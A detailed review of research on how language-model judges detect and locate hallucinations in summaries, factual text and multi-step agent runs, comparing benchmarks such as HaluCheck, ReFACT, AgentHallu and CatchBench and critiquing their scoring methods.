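The researchers suspected that the models failed to flag these claims because they had already learned them as facts. To test this, they turned each claim GPT-4o had missed into a question and measured the probability the model assigned to the answer. Most of the probabilities were close to 1, so the model had already learned most of these facts. The researchers then replaced the true details with similar false ones, for instance by moving a protest from London to another British city. The source supported neither version,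 and the main difference was that the new one was false. GPT-4o flagged 88.1% of the altered claims.

This is good evidence that a claim's truth affects whether the model notices that it is unsupported. The figure may be somewhat inflated, because the test began with errors the model had missed once, and it might have caught a few by luck on a second attempt even if the summaries had not changed. The model may also have recognized the new details as false from memory, rather than by comparing the claims with the source.

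A judge that accepts unsupported additions because they match its memory is unsafe when the document is supposed to override that memory. Yu and colleagues give the example of a customer asking whether a subscription includes priority email support. The terms differ between plans and change over time, so a model's memory of them can't replace the company's current documents. Relying on memory could also have inflated GPT-5.4's count of labelling errors in SHAM-Bench, if the model treated true but unsupported claims as supported.

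### Pointing to the passage that contradicts a claim

A judge can point to the part of the source that shows the answer is wrong, instead of marking words in the answer. RAGTruth doesn't help test this because, as *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* notes, it doesn't link the answers to the corresponding parts of the source.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) tested whether models could find claims that a source contradicts. Selvam and Ghosh took questions that came with a set of passages and had a language model change one fact in every passage that stated it. For example, the original passages reported that attendance in the WNBA, the US women's basketball league, had risen by 48%, and the altered ones gave 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages, and about half of their answers gave the false value.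 The same three models then judged the answers against the original passages, without knowing what had changed. A judge that found an error had to state the wrong claim and cite a passage as evidence.

When the judges flagged an error, they cited one of the altered passages 94.0 to 98.5% of the time, depending on which model had written the answer and which was judging it. The dataset has about 15 passages per question, and the researchers altered three on average, so a random choice would have been right about a fifth of the time. Only 71.0 to 83.6% of the judges' statements of the wrong claim contained the false value itself. Selvam and Ghosh attribute this to paraphrasing, which is plausible, since a judge can describe a reversed court verdict without repeating the answer's words. But a program that searched for the false value to highlight it would often have failed.

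These percentages cover only the answers that a judge flagged. On the 275 questions that passed all the validity checks, the judges missed between 9% and 22% of the answers that adopted the altered claim. They caught 67% of the answers that gave both the true and the false value, compared with 85% of those that gave only the false one.

Selvam and Ghosh mainly wanted to know whether a judge is more lenient toward answers from its own model. They found no sign that it misses more of the planted errors. The detection rate of the judge that shared the answer's model was 0.5 percentage points lower than the average of the other two judges on the same answers, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.7 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

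They also reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the altered claim. In 22 of these apparent false alarms, the answer contained some other real error. One answer credited a lease-accounting rule to the US securities regulator, when the source named a different body. The planted error is a convenient gold label, but it can miss other errors in the answer.

Pointing to a passage is easier than marking words partly because there are fewer possible answers. The judge chooses from about 15 numbered passages, whereas a text of 97 words, the average length in SHAM-Bench, contains 4,753 possible spans (97 × 98 ÷ 2). The passages also have fixed boundaries, so a judge can't lose marks for including a few extra words. In 64% of the records, the researchers had altered more than one passage, any of which counted as correct.

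The type of error probably matters more. Every planted error contradicted the source, so there was always a passage to cite, but there is no such passage for a claim that the source never mentions. Under RT4CHART's rules, the system must cite conflicting sentences for a contradicted claim but no evidence for a baseless one. To show that the library's glass roof is an error, the judge has to establish that the fact sheet doesn't mention it anywhere. The models in FINAL failed most often on claims of this kind, so the high citation rates may not apply to such claims.

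### Searching the source for evidence

*PROBE* (Zhang, Belcak and colleagues, 2026) divides finding a hallucination into four stages and tests each one separately. Its benchmark has 12,000 cases from summarization, question answering and style transfer (rewriting a text in a different style).

The library assistant's first message illustrates the stages. Claim decomposition splits it into two claims, that the library opened in 1913 and that the reading room followed in 1958. Evidence finding retrieves the line in the fact sheet relevant to each claim. Evidence evaluation compares each claim with its line and rejects the first because the two conflict. Hallucination localization then traces the rejected claim back to the word "1913" in the message.

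Zhang and colleagues found that current models struggle mostly with finding evidence. Training on examples from the benchmark substantially improved this stage. All the models they tested also detected hallucinations considerably better when they worked through several steps than when they gave a verdict in response to a single prompt.

Evidence finding is probably weak because it has to search the whole source, while the other stages handle only an answer, or one claim and a few lines of evidence. A mistake in evidence finding also gives the later stages the wrong evidence. The judge that took 1958 for the library's opening year had picked the wrong line, though it still marked the right word.

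The evidence for a claim can also be scattered across several sentences. Yu and colleagues describe a chatbot telling a customer that verified new users can extend their free trial once, by seven days. One sentence of the company's policy limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who have verified their identity, and a third gives the seven days. A judge that finds only one of these sentences could mark the claim as unsupported.

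RT4CHART deals with this by searching the source twice. It first compares each claim with short, overlapping groups of neighbouring sentences. It provisionally labels the claim "contradicted" if any group contradicts it, "entailed" if none contradicts it and at least one supports it, and "baseless" otherwise. The system then rereads the whole source, using the first result only as a hint about where to look. In the free-trial example, no pair of neighbouring sentences contains all the evidence, so the first search labels the true claim baseless and the second corrects it. Yu and colleagues tested the system with parts removed and found that the search through small groups accounted for most of the improvement, while the full rereading helped only on some data.

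Fixed steps did less well in FINAL. Peisakhovsky and colleagues tried a pipeline that split each summary into claims and checked them one at a time. Its average F1 across the four models was 0.55, compared with 0.60 when the models reasoned freely. Both were better than a plain prompt, which averaged 0.46, so the finding doesn't contradict PROBE's. Dividing the work helps a model that would otherwise answer immediately, but it may add little for one that already reasons through the source. It can also make a model miss more errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro found 54% of the errors when it reasoned freely but only 30% with the pipeline.

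## Locating false facts without a source document

Without the fact sheet, a judge reading the library conversation must already know when the library opened or look it up. Only factual errors count then, so the remark about the reading room's glass roof, which is true, is no longer an error.

A judge without a source document can locate only the claims it can recognize as false. Most models would notice if the assistant dated the first moon landing to 1996, but few will know when a particular town library opened. Sometimes the text contradicts itself. If the assistant wrote that the library opened in 1913 and lent its first book in 1890, a judge could tell that something was wrong without knowing either date.

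### Errors that require knowledge

In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026) took Japanese news articles from the publisher Nikkei and replaced names, dates, numbers, units and other words with wrong ones. Journalists wrote the articles, so the errors aren't hallucinations, but finding them takes the same work. With six examples in its prompt and no search, GPT-5.4 found only 38.8% of the wrong words, though 78.7% of the words it marked were errors. Its word-level F1 was 52.0 out of 100.

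The researchers then sorted the errors by what a reader needs to know to notice them. GPT-5.4 did best on errors that the surrounding text reveals. It did much worse on errors that also require knowledge of the world, such as an article that placed the 1994 football World Cup in Brazil instead of the United States. Most of the errors were of this second kind. Wrong units and misplaced digits were relatively easy even when they required some knowledge, because they tend to make a figure absurd. For example, a reader can see that 635 grams is wrong for the record human body weight without knowing the actual record.

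Real errors were even harder to catch, and GPT-5.4's F1 fell to 16.9 on 147 mistakes that Nikkei had printed and later corrected. These mistakes had already got past the newspaper's editors, and some are probably impossible to catch from general knowledge. For example, the paper had written the surname of a manager named Honda with a wrong character that has the same sound, and a judge would have to know of the man to catch the error.

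### Altered encyclopedia passages

The text half of HaluCheck, a benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, applies the same kind of test to 14 models in English and Chinese. The researchers first looked at which details language models get wrong in their own writing, and found high error rates for numbers, dates, and the names of people and man-made things. They then had models insert similar errors into Wikipedia passages and answers to factual questions. The errors attach a fact to the wrong person or place, change a number or date, or add an invented detail. Models from three families made the changes, and a passage stayed in the benchmark only if all three rated it highly.

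The errors come in three levels of subtlety. Obvious errors replace a fact with something unrelated or give a number that is far off. Moderate errors substitute a plausible alternative, such as changing an Indian actress known for Hindi television into a Bangladeshi actress known for Marathi television. Subtle errors are tiny changes or believable additions. For example, one passage about a 1940s song gained a reference to an issue of *Variety* that supposedly explained the song's success.

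The judge can answer that the passage contains a hallucination, that the passage doesn't contain one, or that the judge is uncertain. If it finds a hallucination, it quotes the incorrect words and supplies a correction. Another model then decides whether the quoted words match the labelled error. An "uncertain" answer earns half a point for accuracy, so a judge that always gave this answer would score 50. It earns nothing for localization, because the judge quotes no words.

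The table gives results for seven of the models on the English passages with altered facts. The second column shows how often a judge was right when it gave an answer other than "uncertain", calculated from its accuracy and its share of "uncertain" answers. The correction column covers only errors that the judge located.

| Judge | Accuracy | Right when not uncertain | "Uncertain" answers | Span F1 | Located errors corrected |
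|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.87 | 92 | 16.63 | 72.95 | 86.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.53 | 82 | 0.85 | 60.12 | 72.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.10 | 74 | 8.50 | 46.99 | 64.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.33 | 75 | 15.75 | 42.88 | 63.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 65.28 | 84 | 55.55 | 42.61 | 57.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.50 | 66 | 15.60 | 25.29 | 40.45 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.75 | 54 | 0.30 | 25.38 | 14.99 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is well ahead of the others at every part of the task. It does nearly as well in Chinese, with an accuracy of 84.35 and a span F1 of 70.07, while GPT-5.4 drops to 63.08 and 39.32. Both makers have since released newer models, which may do better. The two models can still be compared because both had the same passages and prompt. The gap between them is larger for localization than for accuracy (30 versus 14 points in English).

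The half credit makes GPT-5-mini hard to rank, because it answered "uncertain" more than half the time. When it gave a definite answer, it was right more often than GPT-5.4, but probably because it did so mainly on the easier passages, whereas GPT-5.4 also attempted harder ones. The two models' span F1 scores are almost the same, although GPT-5-mini marked nothing in most of the passages.

Subtler errors weren't always harder for the judges to detect. Averaged over the 14 models, judges flagged 87.5% of the passages with obvious errors, 76.7% of those with moderate errors and 81.6% of those with subtle ones. Span F1 was also lowest for moderate errors, at 39.5. The levels describe how far the false version is from the truth, not how difficult it is to recognize. Subtle passages can also contain invented embellishments, which may look suspicious even to a judge that can't tell a correct catalogue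 number from a wrong one. These embellishments may also explain why judges corrected subtle errors most often (81.7% of those they had located). The prompt instructs judges to leave the correction blank for anything invented, which is easier than supplying the right number.

### False or merely unfamiliar

HaluCheck also has 500 passages in each language about things that don't exist, such as lunar ceremonies in the "Kingdom of Virell". A judge has no facts about Virell to compare the passage with. It can only detect that the name is unfamiliar, but many real places are unfamiliar to it too.

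The strongest models answered "uncertain" for most of the English passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 93.2% and GPT-5.4 for 92.0%. These answers earn half credit, so the models' recall is only 53.4 and 54.0, even though neither labelled any passage true. For Gemini, half of 93.2 is 46.6, so the remaining 6.8% of passages must all have earned full credit to bring the total to 53.4.

Qwen3-8B scored 95.9 on the same passages, but none of them are true, so a judge that rejects everything would get full marks. Qwen3-8B did little better than guessing on a mixture of true and altered passages, so its high score probably comes from a tendency to reject passages. For a judge that can't look up an unfamiliar kingdom, "uncertain" is arguably the better answer.

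### Thinking, searching and training

Qiu and colleagues tried three ways of improving the judges and tested the first two on five Qwen3 models. On average, these models located and corrected errors in the altered passages more accurately when they reasoned before answering. One passage said that Samsung's television service was integrated with the webOS operating system. While reasoning, the model recalled that webOS belongs to LG and that Samsung uses Tizen, and it caught an error it had missed without reasoning.

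The model in that example already had the relevant fact and only needed to recall it. Reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Reasoning also made the Qwen3 models less likely to answer "uncertain" about the invented entities and more likely to reject them. Rejection was correct for these passages, but the same tendency could lead a judge to reject a true passage about something obscure.

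Web search can supply missing facts, and it generally helped more than reasoning did. With search results in the prompt, the Qwen3 models improved at detection, localization and correction, and they answered "uncertain" less often. Weaker models gained the most, but some still did worse than the best models without search. Search results can be incomplete or irrelevant, and a weak model may not be able to find the useful part.

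In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used a stronger judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, which could run its own searches, to check names, dates, citations and similar details in long texts. To test its accuracy, they paraphrased Wikipedia passages and injected 904 errors. Claude found 729 of these (80.6%) but also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details.

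At these rates, if a text contained 100 such details and 10 were wrong, the judge would flag about 8 of the wrong ones and about 14 correct ones, so most of its flags would be mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues used the judge to label training data, they treated "insufficient information" as a hallucination. If the test followed the same rule, some of the false alarms may be true details for which the search found no evidence, as could easily happen with the opening date of a small library.

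The third approach was fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples of a task. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on sets of 5,000 HaluCheck examples, half of them hallucinated. Both models became better at detecting, locating and correcting the benchmark's errors. The training and test examples shared no facts, so the models can't have improved by memorizing the answers. The researchers think the models learned what hallucinations tend to look like.

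The fine-tuned models may partly have learned what HaluCheck's hallucinations look like. On test sets from other benchmarks, they improved on Chinese text but got worse on English text and agent records. Those sets had labels only for whole texts, so it is unknown whether the improvement in localization would have carried over.

### Do models that know more locate better?

If localization without a source depends on knowledge, models that make fewer factual errors in their own writing should also be better at finding errors in other texts. Qiu and colleagues tested this in Chinese. They had the 14 models describe people, places and things from Chinese Wikipedia, ranging from obscure to popular, and another model checked the claims against Wikipedia. The models' factual accuracy correlated with their span F1 on HaluCheck's Chinese text at 0.832.

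This is consistent with the researchers' interpretation that both tasks draw on the same memory, but the 14 models differ in much more than knowledge. A larger, newer model will usually know more facts, follow instructions more closely and copy spans more precisely, and any of these could raise its localization score. A more convincing test would compare one model's performance on facts it knows and facts it doesn't. Iwamoto and colleagues come closer to this by comparing errors that do and don't require outside knowledge, with the same judge.

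### Negated sentences and swapped terms

Judging scientific text requires more knowledge. For *ReFACT*, Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) collected highly rated answers from r/AskScience, a strictly moderated Reddit forum. A language model then altered each answer by either negating a sentence or replacing a term, for example changing "your DNA" to "your RNA". Human annotators kept only alterations that were coherent, plausible and false. This left 1,001 examples, 527 with a negation and 474 with a swapped term.

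In the localization test, the prompt stated that the answer contained an error, so the judge only had to find it. A location counted as correct if its IoU with the true location was at least 0.5. The table shows the share of correct locations for six of the nine models.

| Judge | Negated sentence | Swapped term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.69 | 0.13 |
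| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.36 | 0.38 |

The larger models located negations far better than swapped terms. Wang and colleagues suggest that the grammar of a negated claim makes it easier to catch, while spotting a wrong technical term takes a deeper understanding of the subject. This is plausible, since a judge with a rough idea of how DNA is copied could reject the statement that cells don't copy it, but might not know which of two similar enzymes does the copying. The alteration process also replaced repeated mentions of a term, so a judge usually couldn't find the error by looking for contradictions within the answer.

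The two tests also set different tasks, which probably explains part of the gap. For a negation, the judge was told that exactly one sentence was wrong and had to return it whole. The answers average more than 130 words, or six or seven typical sentences, so a random pick would be right roughly 15% of the time. For a swapped term, the judge had to return an unspecified number of "entities", each one or more words long, from anywhere in the answer. This allowed many more wrong answers, and a judge that found the right term could still lose credit by copying too many words around it.

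The smaller models' results also suggest that the form of the task mattered. Gemma 3 4B and 12B did slightly better on swapped terms than on negations. Two small Llama models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, got 0% and 2% of the negated sentences right, well below chance, probably because they failed to copy out a single sentence as instructed. To find out whether negations really are easier to locate, researchers would have to ask for a whole sentence in both cases.

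Wang and colleagues also examined 5,826 wrong picks. Of these, 90.6% didn't overlap the actual error at all, and about 61% were unrelated to it in meaning. The judges often picked some other technical term or name that stood out in the text. This failure differs from the one in SHAM-Bench, where GPT-5-mini had a source and its marks overlapped at least partly with three-quarters of the labelled errors. The comparison isn't quite fair, because ReFACT's judges are older and mostly weaker. A judge could also list several terms, so even a list that included the right one could add several wrong picks to the count.

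Correctly locating the swapped term didn't guarantee that the judge knew the original. In a separate test, the researchers blanked out the swapped term and asked nine models for the original. GPT-4o did best, supplying it 28% of the time. Only the exact original wording counted, so the share of correct answers is probably somewhat higher.

Asking the models to reason didn't help in ReFACT. When Gemma 3 27B judged whether an answer contained an error, its score fell from 0.71 with a plain prompt to 0.64 with worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. The benefit Qiu and colleagues found came from Qwen3's built-in thinking mode, so prompting a model to reason may not be a good substitute.

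### Arabic answers with locations and explanations

Most tests so far cover either locating errors or correcting short details. *HalluTruthQA* (Bouchekif, Zighem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that also tests explanations. It has 2,400 Arabic questions about Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, each with a model's answer and a verified one. For every hallucinated answer, the benchmark marks the exact characters that are wrong and includes a written explanation of the error.

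*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026), which extends the benchmark to 4,000 questions, includes a question asking which chapter of the Quran has two places where the reader should prostrate. The model correctly named al-Hajj but gave the verses as 18 and 29. The marked span is just "29", and the explanation confirms the chapter and gives the correct verse, 77. To match this label, a judge must identify that number as the only error.

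Bouchekif and colleagues tested four open models (Allam, Falcon-H1, Qwen32 and Silma) without giving them examples. No model was best at everything. The best scores for each task were:

| Task | Best score |
|---|---|
| Detecting a hallucination (macro-F1) | 0.880 |
| Locating the wrong span (span F1) | 0.516 |
| Verifying the correct fact | 0.852 |
| Explaining the error | 0.644 |

Each task has its own scoring rule, so the explanation score of 0.644 doesn't mean that explaining was easier than locating. The verification task also gives the model six candidate answers, and a model may recognize the right one without being able to say what is wrong with a paragraph of free text.

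Some of the shortfall in localization may come from disagreement about where an error starts and ends. Bekhouche and colleagues report that in the larger version of the benchmark, reviewers agreed closely with the experts who marked the errors, with a character-level F1 of 0.88. That is far above the 0.653 that a typical Mu-SHROOM annotator scored against the majority. But the reviewers checked spans that an expert had already marked, and people are more likely to accept a reasonable boundary than to choose the same one themselves. The 0.88 therefore probably overstates how closely two people would agree if each marked the errors from scratch.

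Later work on this data has focused on detection. Entrants in the competition described in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) only had to detect hallucinations and choose the correct answer, although the data also contains locations and explanations of the hallucinations. One entry, described in *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026), used a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 4 12B and reached a macro-F1 of 0.928 for detection on the Islamic questions.

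### Reading a model's internal activity

A detector can also use a model's internal activations instead of asking for a judgment in words. Obeso and colleagues trained probes, the small classifiers mentioned earlier, on Claude's search-based labels to estimate whether each token belongs to an invented name, date or other detail. On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the best probe caught 72% of the hallucinated details while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. It works while the model is still writing and needs no search, so it takes much less work than a judge that looks everything up. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. On text by SmolLM2, a small open model, about 54% of the starting points marked by their most precise detector using the model's own activations were correct, but it found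 only 23% of the actual starting points. They also found that activations from a different model reading the text can work as well as those of the model that wrote it, though their key comparison rests on only 57 starting points. A probe outputs only a number for each token, so it can draw an editor's attention to "1913" but can't supply the fact that the library opened in 1931 or any other reason for doubting the date.

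## Locating the turn or step where an error began

One mistake can appear many times in a long record, and judges often pick a later step instead of the one where it started. In runs where agents made the errors themselves, the best judges tested so far found the step where the error started about half the time.

### The earliest step that would fix the answer

Liu and colleagues define the root step for their benchmark, AgentHallu, by asking what would have happened if the agent had got one step right. Call the run τ, its final answer y(τ) and the correct answer y_true. Now replace step t with a correct version, let the agent carry on from there, and call the new run τ_t. A step counts as hallucinated if replacing it turns a wrong final answer into the right one. The root step is the earliest of these:

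H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ y_true and y(τ_t) = y_true }

root step = the smallest t in H(τ)

Take the library agent's run from earlier, with the misreading and the calculation now split into separate steps.

| Step | What the agent does | Final answer if only this step is corrected | In H? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the fact sheet, which gives 1931 and 1958 | 45 (there is nothing to correct) | No |
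| 2 | Notes the opening year as 1913 | 27 | Yes |
| 3 | Has a calculator subtract 1913 from 1958 | 27 | Yes |
| 4 | Reports that the library was 45 years old | 27 | Yes |

Correcting any of the last three steps repairs the answer, so the root step is the earliest of them, step 2. Step 3 arguably contains no mistake of its own, because the calculator subtracted correctly. Whether it belongs in H depends on whether a "correct version" of step 3 uses the right year or the year the agent had written down, but the root step is step 2 in both cases.

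Under this definition, a false statement that never affects the final answer can't be the root. If the agent had also named the wrong architect in step 1, a judge that flagged only that name would get no credit, even though the name is a hallucination.

Runs with two separate mistakes are harder to label. Suppose the agent also misread 1958 as 1985 in step 3. Correcting step 2 would give the right answer only if the agent read 1958 correctly when rerun, so the step labeled as the root could change from one rerun to the next.

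AgentHallu's annotators read each run and traced the error back to its source without having to rerun it, so the labels are people's judgments about what a correction would have done. *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failed runs, comes closer to an experiment. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted an error at one step of runs that had succeeded and kept only the runs that then failed. They therefore know which step caused each failure, but the agent didn't make the error itself.

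### How often judges find the root step

AgentHallu has 693 runs from seven agent systems, and 443 of those runs are hallucinated. The tasks range from trivia and competition mathematics to operating software tools. A run has 7.6 steps on average. The judge receives the question and the run but not the correct answer. It must decide whether the final answer is hallucinated and, if so, name the first step responsible and give a reason.

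Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated runs, the best result among 13 models. Chance level was 8.7%. These percentages cover all 443 hallucinated runs, so a model gets no credit when it labels a hallucinated run as clean.

The annotators initially agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases and on the verdict in 98.9%, and settled their remaining disagreements by discussion. Some root steps are therefore open to dispute, but far too few to explain a score of 41.1%. However, the comparison favours the annotators, because they had the correct answers and worked solutions drafted by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and started from language models' suggestions about where the error lay.

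The way Liu and colleagues selected the runs also lowers the scores. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B judge every candidate run, and discarded those on which all four gave the same verdict and the same step. This removed the easy runs, along with any on which all four made the same mistake. At least one of the four was wrong on each remaining run, so their average couldn't exceed 75% if they gave the same answers again in the test. Their average was 28.5%, so the runs are hard even allowing for this limit, but judges would probably do better on an unfiltered collection.

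*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on a different set of natural errors. It used 126 failed runs from Who&When, a 2025 dataset in which people marked the decisive mistake made by a team of agents. The mistakes can be of any kind, so some may not be hallucinations. The task is easier in one respect, because the models are told that the run failed and only have to find the step.

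Eight of the eleven models named the right step in 33.3% to 45.2% of the runs, compared with 11.9% for random guessing. The table gives results for seven of the eleven as shares of the 126 runs. The last column gives results when the judge read the run one step at a time instead of all at once.

| Judge | First choice right | Right step among first three choices | Right when reading step by step |
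|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.452 | 0.667 | 0.397 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.421 | 0.698 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.413 | 0.714 | 0.381 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.405 | 0.754 | 0.317 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.349 | 0.659 | 0.254 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.333 | 0.579 | 0.222 |
| Mistral Small | 0.135 | 0.421 | 0.190 |

With only 126 runs, the differences between GPT-5.5 and the next three models are too small to rank the four models. A rule that ranks steps by their position in the run was right 15.9% of the time, and the weakest models did no better.

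The judges are more useful for narrowing the search to a few steps that a developer could check by hand. DeepSeek-R1 had the right step among its first three choices in three-quarters of the runs. Three random choices would include it in about a third, since the runs average fewer than nine steps.

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues added newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.476 and 0.500 in two attempts. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.452 both times, though it named a different step the second time in 9 of the 126 runs. These scores are at best a small improvement over GPT-5.5. Part of the difficulty may come from the test, which cut each step off after 1,500 characters. This shortened about a quarter of the steps and could have removed some of the evidence.

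### Errors that judges trace to the wrong step

AgentHallu sorts root steps by the kind of mistake the agent made. A planning error is a false premise or a badly chosen subgoal. A retrieval error involves a poor search, a wrong source or a misreported result. A reasoning error is a mistake in inference or calculation. A human-interaction error occurs when the agent accepts false information from the user. Tool-use errors include wrong inputs, unnecessary calls and missing calls. The table shows the percentage of root steps that each judge found.

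| Judge | Planning | Retrieval | Reasoning | Human interaction | Tool use | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.4 | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 14.6 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 29.9 | 28.1 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 3.9 | 35.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.9 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 43.8 | 19.4 | 33.4 |
| GPT-5 | 31.3 | 26.8 | 57.6 | 39.7 | 4.9 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 19.5 | 28.8 | 41.1 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| Chance level | 9.6 | 8.8 | 10.3 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 8.7 |

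Reasoning errors were generally among the easiest to trace. In one run, the agent correctly calculated a number as about 0.3888 (243/625) but then converted it to a different fraction in step 5. GPT-5, acting as the judge, identified step 5 as the source of the error. That step also gave the wrong final answer, so GPT-5 didn't have to trace the error back to an earlier step.

Tracing an error back through several steps is harder. In another run, the agent had to identify a paper's publisher. It guessed "Elsevier" while planning in step 1, and its later searches never confirmed the guess. Qwen3-32B placed the error in step 4, where the agent gave Elsevier as its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a similar mistake on a question about the 1956 Olympics. It placed the error in the final response, but the agent had already relied in step 3 on a search snippet that gave Sweden's bronze medal count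 as zero instead of six.

The same thing happened when a user introduced the error by telling an agent in step 8 that a rockhopper penguin in a video was a king penguin. DeepSeek-V3.1 selected step 10, where the agent repeated the claim. In all three runs, the judge correctly classified the answer as hallucinated but selected the step that stated the error instead of the one that introduced it. Liu and colleagues chose these runs as illustrations and don't report how often judges select the final step, so it isn't clear how much of the low score this mistake explains.

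Tool-use errors were the hardest to locate. The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% accuracy on them, according to the study's results table. The introduction gives that figure as Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, but the table lists Gemini at 14.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with 19.4%. GPT-5 scored below chance, which can happen when a judge labels many faulty runs as error-free and so names no step.

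Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in a run where an agent controlling a car released the brake pedal, which the task didn't require. The action left no visible problem in the text of the run, so a judge could catch it only by tracking the car's state and knowing which actions the task needed. A missing call is presumably even harder to spot, because it leaves no text to check. Claude did better on calls that conflicted with each other, which leave a visible contradiction.

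AgentHallu's prompt also gave the judges little to check the tool calls against. It contains the question and the agent's run, but no separate description of what each tool does or which inputs it accepts. A person debugging the agent would normally have that documentation.

### Reading a run one step at a time

Models scored lower on longer runs. GPT-5 found the root step in 40.3% of AgentHallu runs with up to five steps, but in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Averaged over three models, accuracy fell from 29.9% to 11.4%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracts the judge. The chance of picking the right step at random also falls, from one in five in a five-step run to one in eleven in an eleven-step run, so some of the decline would occur even if the judge read every run equally well.

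One remedy is to hide the later steps from the judge. In step-by-step prompting, the judge first gets the question and step 1, and decides whether that step contains a hallucination. If it finds none, it gets the next step as well, and so on until it flags a step, which is taken as its answer. With the Elsevier run, the judge would have to assess the guess in step 1 before seeing the final answer in step 4.

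This raised GPT-5's step accuracy in AgentHallu from 32.7% to 42.7%, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro's best score with the standard prompt. DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 19.0% to 35.9% and Qwen3-32B from 21.2% to 31.2%. Because the judge rereads the earlier steps each time, GPT-5 used more than three times as many tokens per run (25,454 instead of 7,426). Letting Qwen3-32B think before answering raised its accuracy only to 23.5%.

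*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), the original Who&When study, also found that language models were better at locating the decisive step when they read step by step, but better at naming the responsible agent when they read everything at once. Its explanation was that language models have trouble finding specific information in long texts.

CatchBench found the opposite for most of its models, on runs from the same dataset. Among the models tested both ways, the seven stronger ones did worse step by step and the three weakest did better. Chance could produce GPT-5.5's drop of 5.6 percentage points with 126 runs, but it would not easily explain Llama 3.3 70B's drop of 11.1 points. The conflict with AgentHallu may be partly because newer models have less trouble with a run of eight or nine steps. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-32B gained 10 points in AgentHallu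 and lost 9.5 in CatchBench.

In AgentHallu, a judge that reads the whole run can call it clean and lose the point, while reading step by step gives the judge a new chance to flag an error at every step. CatchBench's judges already know that the run failed, so they gain nothing from extra chances to notice a failure, and an early false alarm makes them pick the wrong step. If this difference affected the results, part of the improvement in AgentHallu came from flagging more hallucinated runs rather than from tracing errors better. The judges' detection scores hardly changed, but those scores average over clean and hallucinated runs, so an increase in false alarms could have offset an increase in correct ones.

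CatchBench also showed the judge less of each step when it read step by step, up to 1,200 characters instead of 1,500. A fair comparison would use the same limit. For now, step-by-step reading is worth trying when a judge also has to decide whether anything went wrong, but there is little evidence that it helps a strong judge diagnose a run already known to have failed.

### Why HaluCheck's scores are so much higher

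HaluCheck, by Qiu and colleagues, reports far better results in its agent half than AgentHallu does. On English runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the first hallucinated turn 76.16% of the time, GPT-5.4 73.31%, and Llama 3.3 70B 70.43%. Better models can't explain the difference, because Llama 3.3 70B scored only 7.2% in AgentHallu.

Most of Llama's gap comes from which runs each benchmark counts. HaluCheck's root-turn accuracy covers only the hallucinated runs that the judge flagged, whereas AgentHallu's step accuracy covers all hallucinated runs. Suppose a judge sees 100 hallucinated runs, flags 60 and names the right place in 45 of those 60. Its accuracy would be 75% under HaluCheck's measure and 45% under AgentHallu's.

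AgentHallu's published detection scores can be used to calculate how many bad runs each judge flagged. The table uses those counts to recalculate step accuracy by HaluCheck's rule for the five models that appear in both benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B flagged only about 16% of the bad runs, and it named the right step in about 45% of those it flagged.

| Judge | AgentHallu, all hallucinated runs | AgentHallu, flagged runs only (calculated) | HaluCheck English, flagged runs only |
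|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 35.0 | 58 | 70.24 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.2 | 41 | 68.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.1 | 40 | 65.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2 | 45 | 70.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 16 | 54.32 |

By the same calculation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 41.1% becomes about 51%. Changing the rule closes much of the gap, but HaluCheck's scores are still 13 to 38 points higher for the shared models.

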